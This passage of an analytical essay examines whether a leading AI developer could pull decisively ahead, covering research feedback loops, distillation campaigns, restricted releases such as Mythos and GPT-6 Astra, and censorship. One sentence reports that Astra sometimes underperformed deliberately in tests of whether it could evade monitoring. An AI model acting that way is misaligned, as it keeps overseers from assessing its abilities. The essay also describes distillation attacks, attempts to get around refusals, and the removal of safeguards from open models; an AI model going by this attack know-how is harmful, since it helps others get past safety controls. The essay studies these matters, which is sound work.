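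OpenAI's internal data look less dramatic, putting the 80% time horizon on research tasks at roughly 15 minutes. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam notes that even on research tasks that would take a person under 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. He would expect a horizon of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol based on the ECI, and he takes the shortfall as a sign that AI is far from doing research by itself.

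His conclusion is compatible with METR's. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly speeds them up as an assistant, and an assistant can be valuable even if someone has to correct it every 15 minutes. Cunningham and colleagues also note OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used to run its own coding models grew a hundredfold in six months. OpenAI probably wouldn't have increased that share so much if the models didn't help, but the increase doesn't measure how much they helped.

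### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Some of AI's contribution comes from better models and some from running more copies of them. Only the part due to better models belongs in k, and it has to outweigh the growing difficulty of research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether progress would keep speeding up if staff, compute and every other outside input stayed fixed. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and the test multiplies three numbers:

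return to research × research gain per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (how little compute a given capability requires) divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. The last number is about 6.5, because a gain of about 6.5 ECI points goes with multiplying effective compute by e, or about 2.7. The middle number must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

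They estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from a time when studies had found no clear benefit from AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, so the loop has a little under 60% of the required strength. They consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate.

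A loop of that strength still speeds up progress. If one point of improvement leads to a further 0.56 points, those to a further 0.32, and so on, the total is 2.3 points. But the successive gains shrink toward zero. In the model above, k would be slightly negative with all outside inputs fixed, and a leader would slow down as it ran into harder problems, even if its rivals weren't catching up.

The threshold may be too low. The 6.5 figure comes from comparing models across the whole field, where newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so it may include some gains that came from algorithms rather than compute. Ho and colleagues' estimate within single families of models converts to about 4 points on the same scale, which would raise the threshold to 25% per point.

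Naam thinks the loop would need to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, a much larger shortfall than Cunningham and colleagues find. In their formula, his range corresponds to AI having made research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points, rather than four times as productive. That is at the low end of the 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers in general reported in a METR survey. Most of the disagreement could therefore be about how far to trust people's estimates of their own productivity.

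More recent gains could be larger than the average. Anthropic's staff said the newest internal model gave them twice the productivity gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the two models are less than about 4.5 ECI points apart, that doubling alone would amount to more than 15% per point. The figure comes from the same weak polls, so it is a reason to measure the latest gains properly, not a sign that the threshold has been passed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

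*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, much as Cunningham and colleagues do. It finds that a system can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, which makes detection even harder. Progress can also be fast without being self-amplifying. Outsiders watching benchmark scores could therefore miss self-amplification or infer it when it isn't happening.

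Economists and AI writers disagree about how k will change. Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, summarises a post by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of progress requires more resources than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit addition to solving a famous open problem in about three years. In both fields, persistence and many inexpensive attempts help produce results. The comparison is strongest for improvements that a program can test in minutes, and weaker for a new design whose value shows only after a large and expensive training run.

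Cunningham and colleagues describe how a bottleneck could end a burst of fast progress. If AI can improve one part of the training process but not another, the second part limits further progress once the first is nearly perfect. For example, if software already runs the chips at 50% of their theoretical maximum speed, improving the software can at most double that speed. A leader would pull ahead during such a burst, but followers could catch up while the leader's progress was stalled.

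METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it says it changed its mind about this several times and isn't confident. Two of the economists who wrote the September paper say in a note for METR (2026) that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration either. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says one reason for this uncertainty is that nearly all the evidence consists of what companies choose to release.

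### How fast a past capability gets cheaper

A follower with less compute can reach a level the leader has already reached once better algorithms have sufficiently reduced the compute needed. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. One widely used estimate, which covers only the first stage of training, is a factor of 3 a year. Two estimates that cover the whole process are 3.5 and 10. The work of Gundlach and colleagues on scale implies a factor of 2.5 a year for models at the frontier and only 1.5 for small ones.

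The range matters a lot to a follower. Suppose Birch has a fixed compute budget, a tenth of what Alder used for a certain model.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until Birch can match Alder's model |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5.7 years |
| 2.5 times | 2.5 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years |
| 3.5 times | 1.8 years |
| 10 times | 1.0 year |

Real followers also buy more chips. If Birch's compute grew 3.3 times a year, as fast as the world's total stock of AI chips, the factor of 3 would mean a wait of one year instead of two.

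These rates describe progress that reaches every company, including the leader, whereas δ is the extra progress a follower makes because it is behind. Nobody seems to have measured δ directly, but changes in the gap give a rough idea of k − δ. Epoch AI's average gap between open-weight and closed models went from 7 points to 8 in about 1.8 years, which would make k − δ about 0.07 a year, or 0.25 at the upper end of the measured interval. If k was 0.5 throughout, δ must have been between 0.25 and about 0.5. But most of those measurements predate the acceleration that METR found, so k was probably smaller then, and a low δ would have been enough to hold the gap steady.

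### Fewer chips, fewer researchers

Export controls on chips limit how many experiments a follower can run, as well as the size of its largest model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its R&D compute in 2024 for final training runs. The rest went on experiments and other training that never reached a public product, and the ratio is similar at Chinese companies. A follower that knows which experiments worked can skip many that failed, which helps it catch up, but it still needs chips to run the remaining experiments.

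AI agents that do research need chips to run. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform alone. A company with a tenth of the chips could run about a tenth as many agents of the same kind, or the same number of weaker ones. As AI does more of the research, a shortage of chips would limit research more, much as a shortage of scientists does.

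In the model, the first effect of fewer chips is to lower the follower's baseline r. With k = 0.5 and δ = 1, if a shortage slows Birch by 4 points a year, the gap would settle at 8 points, about what Epoch AI measured in early 2026. If k then rose to 0.75, the same shortage would lead to a steady gap of 16 points. A steady gap is therefore compatible with fairly strong feedback, and the gap can widen a good deal before k exceeds δ.

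A shortage of AI researchers would also lower the follower's k, which changes the result. Suppose Alder's k is 0.5, Birch's is 0.25, and δ is still 1. Birch's catch-up is now much stronger than either company's feedback, but the gap in points eventually doubles every 1.4 years, the same rate at which Alder grows. The lag settles at a little over five months. So the rule that feedback must exceed catch-up holds only when the companies benefit equally from their AI. If one benefits more than the other, any positive feedback that lasts will make the gap grow exponentially on a logarithmic scale, while the follower stays a constant time behind.

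How much chips matter also depends on the kind of algorithms AI discovers. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which an algorithm helps only a developer with enough compute to use it. If T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms, effective compute is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T. Suppose both companies know algorithms with A = 100, but Alder has T = 100 and Birch has T = 10. Alder's effective compute is then 10,000 and Birch's is 100, so a tenfold gap in training compute produces a hundredfold gap in effective compute. If effective compute were A times T, the gap would be only tenfold.

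Past progress has favoured large amounts of compute, but that may be because the companies doing the research had plenty of it. A company short of chips has a strong reason to look for algorithms that need fewer. If AI research agents become good at finding these, export controls could push followers towards discoveries that make chips matter less. The controls have not been in place long enough to tell how strong this effect is. Tom's Hardware reported a forecast of a nine-month Chinese lag, but the forecast assumes the loss of both chips and stronger models' outputs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of chips.

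A lead in AI research may also stay within AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate first in narrow abilities, such as optimising code, where a program can check the result immediately. A company could then be far ahead of its rivals at writing training software but only months ahead in the broader abilities it would need to gain power over what other people can learn.

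## How far a leader can withhold its models and methods

The argument's third premise is that a large enough lead lets the leader restrict what others can learn. The weaker form of this premise covers only what the leader alone has, such as a model nobody else can match or a training method nobody else has found. Any company can decline to share these, but whether they stay exclusive also depends on what leaks and what rivals work out for themselves.

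### Weights, access, answers and methods

Closed developers guard their models' weights most closely, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without permission. Anthropic added security measures when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to protect its weights from non-state attackers. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of GPT-6 Astra and tightened access controls, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Developers decide whether to publish their weights, but a government can forbid them to send weights abroad. US export controls cover direct transfers of weights as well as chips, as Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* notes.

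A developer can also let people use a model without giving them the weights, and can choose who gets access. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, citing national security in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

Customers with access still don't get every answer. Developers train models to refuse some requests and run separate programs, called classifiers, that look for abuse and can stop a task. The developer writes the rules, and the software applies them case by case. A system can also underperform without being asked to. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra sometimes did so deliberately in adversarial tests of whether it could evade monitoring.

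Methods are the easiest to withhold, since a company can choose not to publish them. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown credited new general-purpose techniques but gave no details, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025).

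### Two limited releases

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. The company said AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The programme began with nearly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more from over 15 countries, including power, water and telecoms companies, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Anthropic said that a successful attack on any partner's software could be catastrophic, and that early access let partners look for flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

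In the same month, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 publicly but kept Mythos restricted, as TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* reports. By scaling01's figures, Fable 5 is one ECI point behind Mythos Preview, well within the margin of error. So about two months after the announcement, the public could use a model of roughly the same general ability, and Anthropic was still withholding mainly hacking skill.

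OpenAI similarly restricted access to some functions of a single model. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools, the model could find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, with little human guidance. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It then planned a general release, but reserved the advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers and, later, for defenders in the Daybreak Blue programme.

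In OpenAI's own test of attempts to get around the rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers and account checks have to catch the roughly one in twelve that Astra complied with.

Both companies chose for themselves who got access. The US government nearly gained a small role in such decisions through an executive order on software flaws found by AI. The order would have let the government share information about the flaws with critical institutions before the models became public. President Trump was due to sign it, but Engadget reports that the signing was postponed at the last minute because he and the technology industry objected.

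### Published answers from an unpublished model

In mathematics, OpenAI did the reverse, publishing answers while withholding the model. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported results on problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. In October, the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

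OpenAI kept the model but withheld little of the mathematics it chose to publish, because mathematicians can check a proof without the model that produced it. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a version that a computer can verify.

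OpenAI withheld most of what would explain how its unreleased model found the proofs. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says the reasoning summaries cover only 10 of the families, and that OpenAI has given no date for releasing the model. An advisory group of mathematicians formed by OpenAI had urged AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the compute. OpenAI gave an average figure for the compute but did not disclose the prompts or the model's name, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

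In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland responds to OpenAI's claim that nearly every paper came from one agent answering one prompt. He would treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and other people can replicate the results.

### How knowledge gets out

Even an announcement that doesn't explain the method helps rivals. Other laboratories now have reason to believe that a general-purpose model can solve open research problems with about three hours of heavy computing each, so they can spend money on trying to do the same with less fear of failing.

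Published papers reveal more and contribute to the shared progress that Mertens and colleagues measured, but that estimate also includes anything that spreads between companies in other ways. Researchers who change employers take methods with them, along with knowledge of what failed, which companies rarely publish. There seems to be no public estimate of how much these moves contribute to shared progress.

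Rivals can also make the same discoveries independently. In the week of OpenAI's Olympiad result, The Decoder reported rumours that Google DeepMind had won gold too, and International Business Times lists both companies' systems as reaching that level. When two companies get the same result at about the same time, neither gains much by hiding its method from the other. The lead on the ECI passed between American companies seven times in a year and a half, so none of them kept a decisive method to itself for long. But those companies all have enormous computing power, and a follower with much less might need far longer to make the same discoveries.

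A thief who copied the weights would get the whole model at once. Measures designed to stop criminals may not stop a state's intelligence service. Because a victim might never notice the theft, the public record is a poor guide to how often weights are stolen.

### Distillation, charges and denials

Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is the best-documented way for others to obtain a leader's capabilities. Laboratories routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones. A closed developer can't rule out distillation by others while it sells access, because every answer could become training material. Anthropic has published counts of what it considers illicit distillation campaigns against Claude.

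| Company accused | When | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | over 13 million |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | over 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 150 million |

Anthropic says the first three campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The 28.8 million figure comes from a letter to two US senators, described in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. The last figure, which overlaps with the 28.8 million, comes from a September report containing accusations against seven Chinese laboratories.

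OpenAI reports a smaller campaign in July, in which more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests. It says people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the campaign. The attempts were "not necessarily successful", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

In July, Moonshot denied making Kimi K3 by distillation. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said at the time that nobody could yet be sure if Moonshot had trained on answers from his company's models. China's commerce ministry said the charges had no basis in fact or law and accused the United States of turning a normal industry technique into a political weapon (Now Finance, *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈 月之暗面借Claude「過橋」*). *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes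 a former research director at the Chinese company SenseTime who accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

Some of these replies dispute the facts, while others dispute that distillation is wrong. The accusers have published detailed numbers, and three US security agencies have made the same charge, but outsiders can't inspect the account records behind the numbers. Music publishers are also suing Anthropic for training Claude on song lyrics without a licence, which Anthropic defends as fair use. That defence makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that learning from other people's work without permission is wrong in itself, though it has no bearing on whether Alibaba used fake accounts.

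### How much distillation contributes

The number of exchanges doesn't show how much a follower gained from them. Anthropic claimed in February that Chinese laboratories' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities they extracted from American models. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company could not quantify them precisely. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer because it supports export controls on chips, and followers' progress is weaker evidence that the controls have failed if it came from copying.

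OpenAI's models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, but users see only a summary of it. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that the full reasoning is valuable for training because it can contain information the final answer leaves out. In an experiment, the researchers trained copies of one student model on a stronger model's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. Some copies got the exact reasoning, and others got only what a user would see.

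After the first round of training, the students with the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that after a further round, they stayed ahead only when they could use the largest amount of computing tested, while the other students did better with less computing. Hiding the reasoning therefore seems to help somewhat. The comparison doesn't measure the full effect of distillation, because both groups learned from the stronger model.

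In the model of feedback and catch-up, the gap grows if the feedback k exceeds the catch-up rate δ, so the effect of withholding depends on how much of the catch-up comes from distillation. Suppose k is 0.5 and δ is 1, so the gap is halving every 1.4 years. If distillation supplies 30% of the catch-up and the leader blocks all of it, δ falls to 0.7 and the gap still shrinks, but it halves only every 3.5 years. If distillation supplies 60%, δ falls to 0.4 and the gap starts to grow, doubling about every seven years. With these numbers, blocking distillation makes the gap grow only if distillation supplies more than half of the catch-up.

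### Defences against distillation

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new measures had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The company restricts how reasoning text can move between accounts, uses classifiers to block attempts to extract it, and bans, limits or bills persistent offenders, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. OpenAI reported in November that attacks on one kind of hidden reasoning succeeded 0.2% of the time in its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, down from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards. For a second kind, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

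Anthropic's range is wide, since a 90% cut leaves ten times as much as a 99% cut. The company counts reasoning text rather than exchanges, but if the same cuts had applied to Alibaba's 150 million exchanges, a 90% cut would have left 15 million, nearly as many as the three campaigns reported in February combined. A 99% cut would have left 1.5 million, still ten times DeepSeek's total.

Both companies measured their own defences. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that no independent auditor has confirmed Anthropic's figures, and that the figures don't show whether the distillers have gone to other providers. A follower needs only one provider with weak defences, so one company's measures protect little unless its closest rivals defend themselves too. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation attempts, though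 Anthropic complains that antitrust rules make this harder.

The defences also cost money and inconvenience customers. Anthropic says it turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and significant revenue. It puts the share of false alarms below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If that rate applies to individual requests, a business sending 10,000 a day could have up to ten wrongly blocked.

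If distillation contributed as much as Anthropic claims, Chinese models should fall further behind over the following year. But the US government also tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies that autumn, so a longer lag in 2027 could come from less distillation or from reduced access to chips. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Z.ai has delayed releases for lack of chips and that DeepSeek is struggling with hidden reasoning.

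### How long a capability stays exclusive

A follower's time lag puts an upper limit on how well all this secrecy has worked. Suppose Birch releases a model that matches Alder's six months after Alder's came out. Alder's capability was then exclusive for at most six months after its release, whether Birch copied it, hired for it or rediscovered it. The time before release has to be added:

time exclusive ≤ follower's lag + time the leader held the model before release

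Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before its announcement. In early 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to six months. Adding the six weeks to that lag, a typical frontier capability was exclusive to closed developers for at most five and a half to seven and a half months. A leading developer's advantage over its nearest American rival often lasted only weeks.

The bound fails for capabilities that a company never discloses, because outsiders can't tell when a follower has matched them. In 2025, an OpenAI researcher quoted by the programmer Simon Willison said that people at frontier laboratories usually know where capabilities are "months before anyone else". OpenAI's mathematical model was still unreleased in October 2026, so its period of exclusive use had no known end. If a leader stopped releasing models altogether, outsiders could hardly tell whether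 it was still improving.

The bound also doesn't hold for capabilities that followers can't afford to reproduce. Every published lag is for a level that some follower has reached, so the averages leave out levels that none has reached yet. A follower whose model matches the leader's on a test may still be unable to run it on the same scale. OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 mathematical problems. A university with an equally good model and a few machines could try only a handful, so it would miss most of the discoveries even though its measured lag was zero.

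### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that finds a closed model too dangerous can change it, ban users or switch it off, but it has no such control over copies of an open model once people have downloaded the weights. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Monitoring, classifiers and limits on users all depend on the developer controlling access to the model. Users can also remove the refusals trained into an open model, and AISI found the safeguards of the open models it tested largely ineffective.

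Open weights therefore set a floor under what others can do. Anthropic says Z.ai drew on the cyber capabilities of leading American models to build GLM-5.3, which a US government centre judged the most capable open-weight model for cyber work so far. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters about the allegation. If the allegation is true, better defences can slow further copying but can't undo the release of GLM-5.3. A leader that only withholds its own models can widen its lead over open-weight models, but it can't reduce what those already released let others do.

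The same permanence benefits users, who can run an open model privately, adapt it, and rely on it without fear that a provider will alter or withdraw it.

### Whether developers should restrict access

AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. People with access to the strongest closed systems can find and repair flaws before attackers get the same capability without safeguards. Astra found two previously unknown flaws during a single evaluation, and OpenAI has begun reporting them to the software's maintainers. Another reason to wait is that a developer can widen a limited release later but can't narrow an open one. Control is also simplest while few companies have the capability. Fogelson and colleagues note that once it has spread, regulation may need compliance from many actors or enforcement through hardware.

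But restrictions also hinder the defenders they are meant to help. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate security work, and occasionally work unrelated to security. A hospital or water company outside Project Glasswing gets no head start, and a private company decides whom to admit. Secrecy also makes claims about a model harder to check, as the mathematicians found, and the company asking for trust profits from keeping competitors out.

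The case for restriction is strong when the capability is narrow and dangerous, defenders can use the time, and the developer says when the restriction will end. It is much weaker for general ability or scientific methods, where delay mostly keeps knowledge from other people. Mythos meets the first two conditions but not the third, because Anthropic has promised to release models of that level once it has "highly robust safeguards" and will itself judge when it has them.

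## Whether a far more capable system could control information that others hold

A company that refuses to share its own model doesn't take away anyone's access to textbooks, published papers or open-weight models they have already downloaded. A stronger restriction would require the leader to cut people off from information that already exists outside the company. Governments have long tried to do this, and detailed studies of China's attempt show that a censor needs more than intelligence.

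### Four ways to cut people off

Suppose Birch's researchers have described a training method in a public paper, and Alder wants nobody to use it. Alder could destroy the copies of the paper or block the websites and networks through which people reach them. If most researchers find papers by asking Alder's assistant, Alder could make the assistant omit this one. Alder could also publish many papers with plausible but wrong versions of the method, so that readers can't tell which version works.

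| Form of control | What the censor needs besides capability | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing copies | Access to nearly every place that stores them, through law, force or hacking | One copy the censor doesn't know about |
| Blocking channels | Physical or legal control of networks, or a way to keep sites offline | Another route |
| Filtering answers | Many users who rely on its system, and secrecy | A second source |
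| Drowning or discrediting the truth | Accounts on platforms that reach the audience, and time before people check | A source readers trust, or a way to test the claim |

In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, the political scientist Margaret Roberts (2017) sorts China's methods into fear, friction and flooding. Friction means making information take more time or money to reach. It covers both blocking websites and removing posts, since people can often still find the information somewhere. Flooding means producing distracting material. Fear means threatening to punish people for what they say, and China uses it mainly against journalists, activists and others with large audiences. Fear has no row in the table because it stops people from sharing information at all, and it requires someone who can carry out the threat.

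### Removing copies

Suppose 1,000 people each hold a copy of Birch's paper, and Alder has a 99% chance of destroying any given copy. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that Alder destroys them all is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 23,000. On average ten copies survive, and one is enough to make more.

If Alder became a thousand times more reliable and missed only one copy in 100,000, it would have a 99% chance of destroying all 1,000 copies. But the paper's readers could cancel this improvement by making a thousand times as many copies. Alder's chance of destroying all one million would again be about 1 in 22,000. The readers have the easier task because copying a file takes almost no effort.

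How independently the copies are stored matters more than how many there are. If the 1,000 people store their copies with ten cloud companies, and Alder has an independent 99% chance of getting each company to delete its copies, it succeeds with all ten about 90% of the time. If everyone uses the same company, it succeeds 99% of the time.

A common supplier can have the same effect even if everyone stores the paper at home. Suppose the copies are on 1,000 computers that all install updates from one software company, and Alder has a 5% chance of inserting a destructive program into an update. The chance of losing every copy is then at least 5%, more than a thousand times the figure for independent copies. A printout or a disconnected drive would survive such an update.

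Large AI models are easier to suppress than papers. Kimi K3's files are so large that few people are likely to keep a copy. If most users reach the model through a handful of hosting companies, a censor with power over those companies could cut off access for nearly everyone. The censor still couldn't be sure of removing a copy held by a rival laboratory.

King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before censors could remove them, then later checked which ones were gone. Censors had removed about 13%, and most of the removals the researchers timed came within 24 hours of posting.

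The censors mostly left criticism of the government alone, however harsh, and concentrated on removing posts that might lead people to gather or act together. When discussion surged around a protest or similar event, the share of posts they removed rose by 27 percentage points on average, but it hardly changed when the surge was about government policy. They even removed posts about a false rumour that salt protects against radiation, apparently because the rumour had sent crowds to buy salt.

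This took a huge workforce. Each site employed up to 1,000 censors, and the state had 20,000 to 50,000 internet police and monitors. They read posts by hand because the software of the time couldn't judge them accurately, and users easily fooled keyword filters, for example by writing "river crab", which in Chinese sounds like "harmonious", from the official slogan "harmonious society". A language model could probably do much of this reading now, and it would recognize such wordplay. But the censors had power over the websites because the government could fine or close companies that disobeyed, and better reading wouldn't have given them that power.

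### Blocking channels

A censor may want to read messages before deciding which ones to stop. Encryption prevents this by scrambling a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A common kind of key is a string of 128 zeros and ones, which allows 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible keys. A machine that tried 10^18 keys a second would need

3.4 × 10^38 / 10^18 = 3.4 × 10^20 seconds ≈ 10^13 years

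to try them all, which is hundreds of times the age of the universe. A machine a thousand times faster would still need about ten billion years. To finish within a year, the original machine's speed would have to double 44 times. Users could then switch to 256-bit keys, which would take another 128 doublings to overcome.

The calculation only rules out guessing the key. A new mathematical attack might eliminate most keys, and if 2^80 remained, the original machine could try them all in two weeks. Nobody has published an attack that comes close to this on AES, the most widely used cipher. AI systems have begun to solve open mathematical problems, so a far more capable one would have a better chance of finding such an attack, if one exists. It could also avoid the cipher by stealing the key from someone's laptop. This seems more likely, because GPT-6 Astra has already found previously unknown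 software flaws.

Encryption hides what a message contains but doesn't guarantee delivery. A censor can block messages it can't read, for instance by cutting every connection to a particular server. Even a far more intelligent censor would need control of the network to do this.

Blocking can work well even when it is easy to evade. China's Great Firewall stops people in mainland China from reaching many foreign websites, but they can get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a computer abroad. Yet Roberts cites surveys in which only 3 to 5% of urban residents said they used one. About as many regular Twitter users posted from mainland China as from Hong Kong, where Twitter wasn't blocked, although the mainland has around 100 times as many people online.

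Only half of urban internet users knew that the firewall existed. Among those who knew it could be bypassed but didn't bypass it, many said they had no reason to, didn't know how, or found it too much bother. Very few said they were afraid.

People who evade China's firewall tend to be younger, richer, better educated and more interested in foreign affairs. According to *Resilience to Online Censorship* (2020), resisting censorship takes awareness of it, an incentive to find the information, and the resources to get around it. A rival laboratory has all three. Barriers that keep most of the public from looking for a blocked article might barely slow Birch's researchers, who know what they are looking for and can pay to get it. China's success is therefore better evidence of what a leader could keep from the public than of what it could keep from competitors. Some researchers would still lose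 out, since Chinese scientists have complained that the firewall holds back their work.

Blocking can also backfire if it comes suddenly. China blocked Instagram in September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, found that the block led millions of people to get VPNs to keep using Instagram. Many then joined Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked for years, and began reading banned political pages on Wikipedia, although they had shown no interest in politics before. The results suggest that a censor does better by blocking things before people get used to them, which takes patience and planning. Hobbs and Roberts don't conclude that censorship generally fails.

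An attacker without legal control of the network can still block a website by overwhelming its server with traffic. According to a Tech Policy Press article about attacks on news websites, based on research in Venezuela, this works wherever the server is. Readers see only a page that won't load, and investigators struggle to identify the attacker. Skill at hacking could give a leader an advantage in such attacks. But the attack has to continue for as long as the censor wants the site offline, and the publisher can post the same material elsewhere in the meantime.

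### Filtering answers

A person who relies on an AI assistant to find information may never learn what it leaves out. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, the four models from China refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the other five between 0% and 2.8%. The difference was much smaller on less sensitive topics, so weaker technology in the Chinese models can't explain all of it.

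Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. Chinese rules require AI companies to restrict political content, but Pan and Xu caution that their comparison can't prove the rules caused the refusals.

A more controlled experiment supports the idea that these models reflect a censor's priorities. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the setting was China than when it was the United States or an invented country. They were also less likely to help organise people than to help express an opinion, even when the organisers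 supported the government, a distinction China's human censors had also made.

It is less clear from this experiment whether Chinese models are more restrictive about politics overall. The gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful requests of similar severity. But if the country labels are shuffled at random among the eight models, about a quarter of the arrangements give a difference at least that large.

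Users notice refusals more easily than omissions. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek on 646 politically sensitive topics, and only 12 produced an error message or an empty answer. More often, the model's written reasoning included material that its final answer left out or toned down. The researchers could detect this by reading the reasoning, which is harder to do with OpenAI's models because the company hides their full reasoning.

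Another way to find omissions is to ask a different company's assistant. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia by asking them about political figures in six languages. It found refusals or omissions across the models, mostly tailored to the provider's home audience. A Russian model might therefore supply what an American one omits, and vice versa.

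This check fails when different assistants have the same gap. Liu and colleagues note that a restriction in a model's weights carries over to every copy and modified version. A model distilled from a filtered one might also inherit some of its omissions.

Training text can also spread a bias to models whose developers never chose it. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that the American models GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Pan and Xu point out that Chinese government positions appear in widely used training data, while decades of censorship have kept other material out of it. If that is the cause, a government has influenced its rivals' models by controlling much of what people publish in Chinese, without having a better model of its own.

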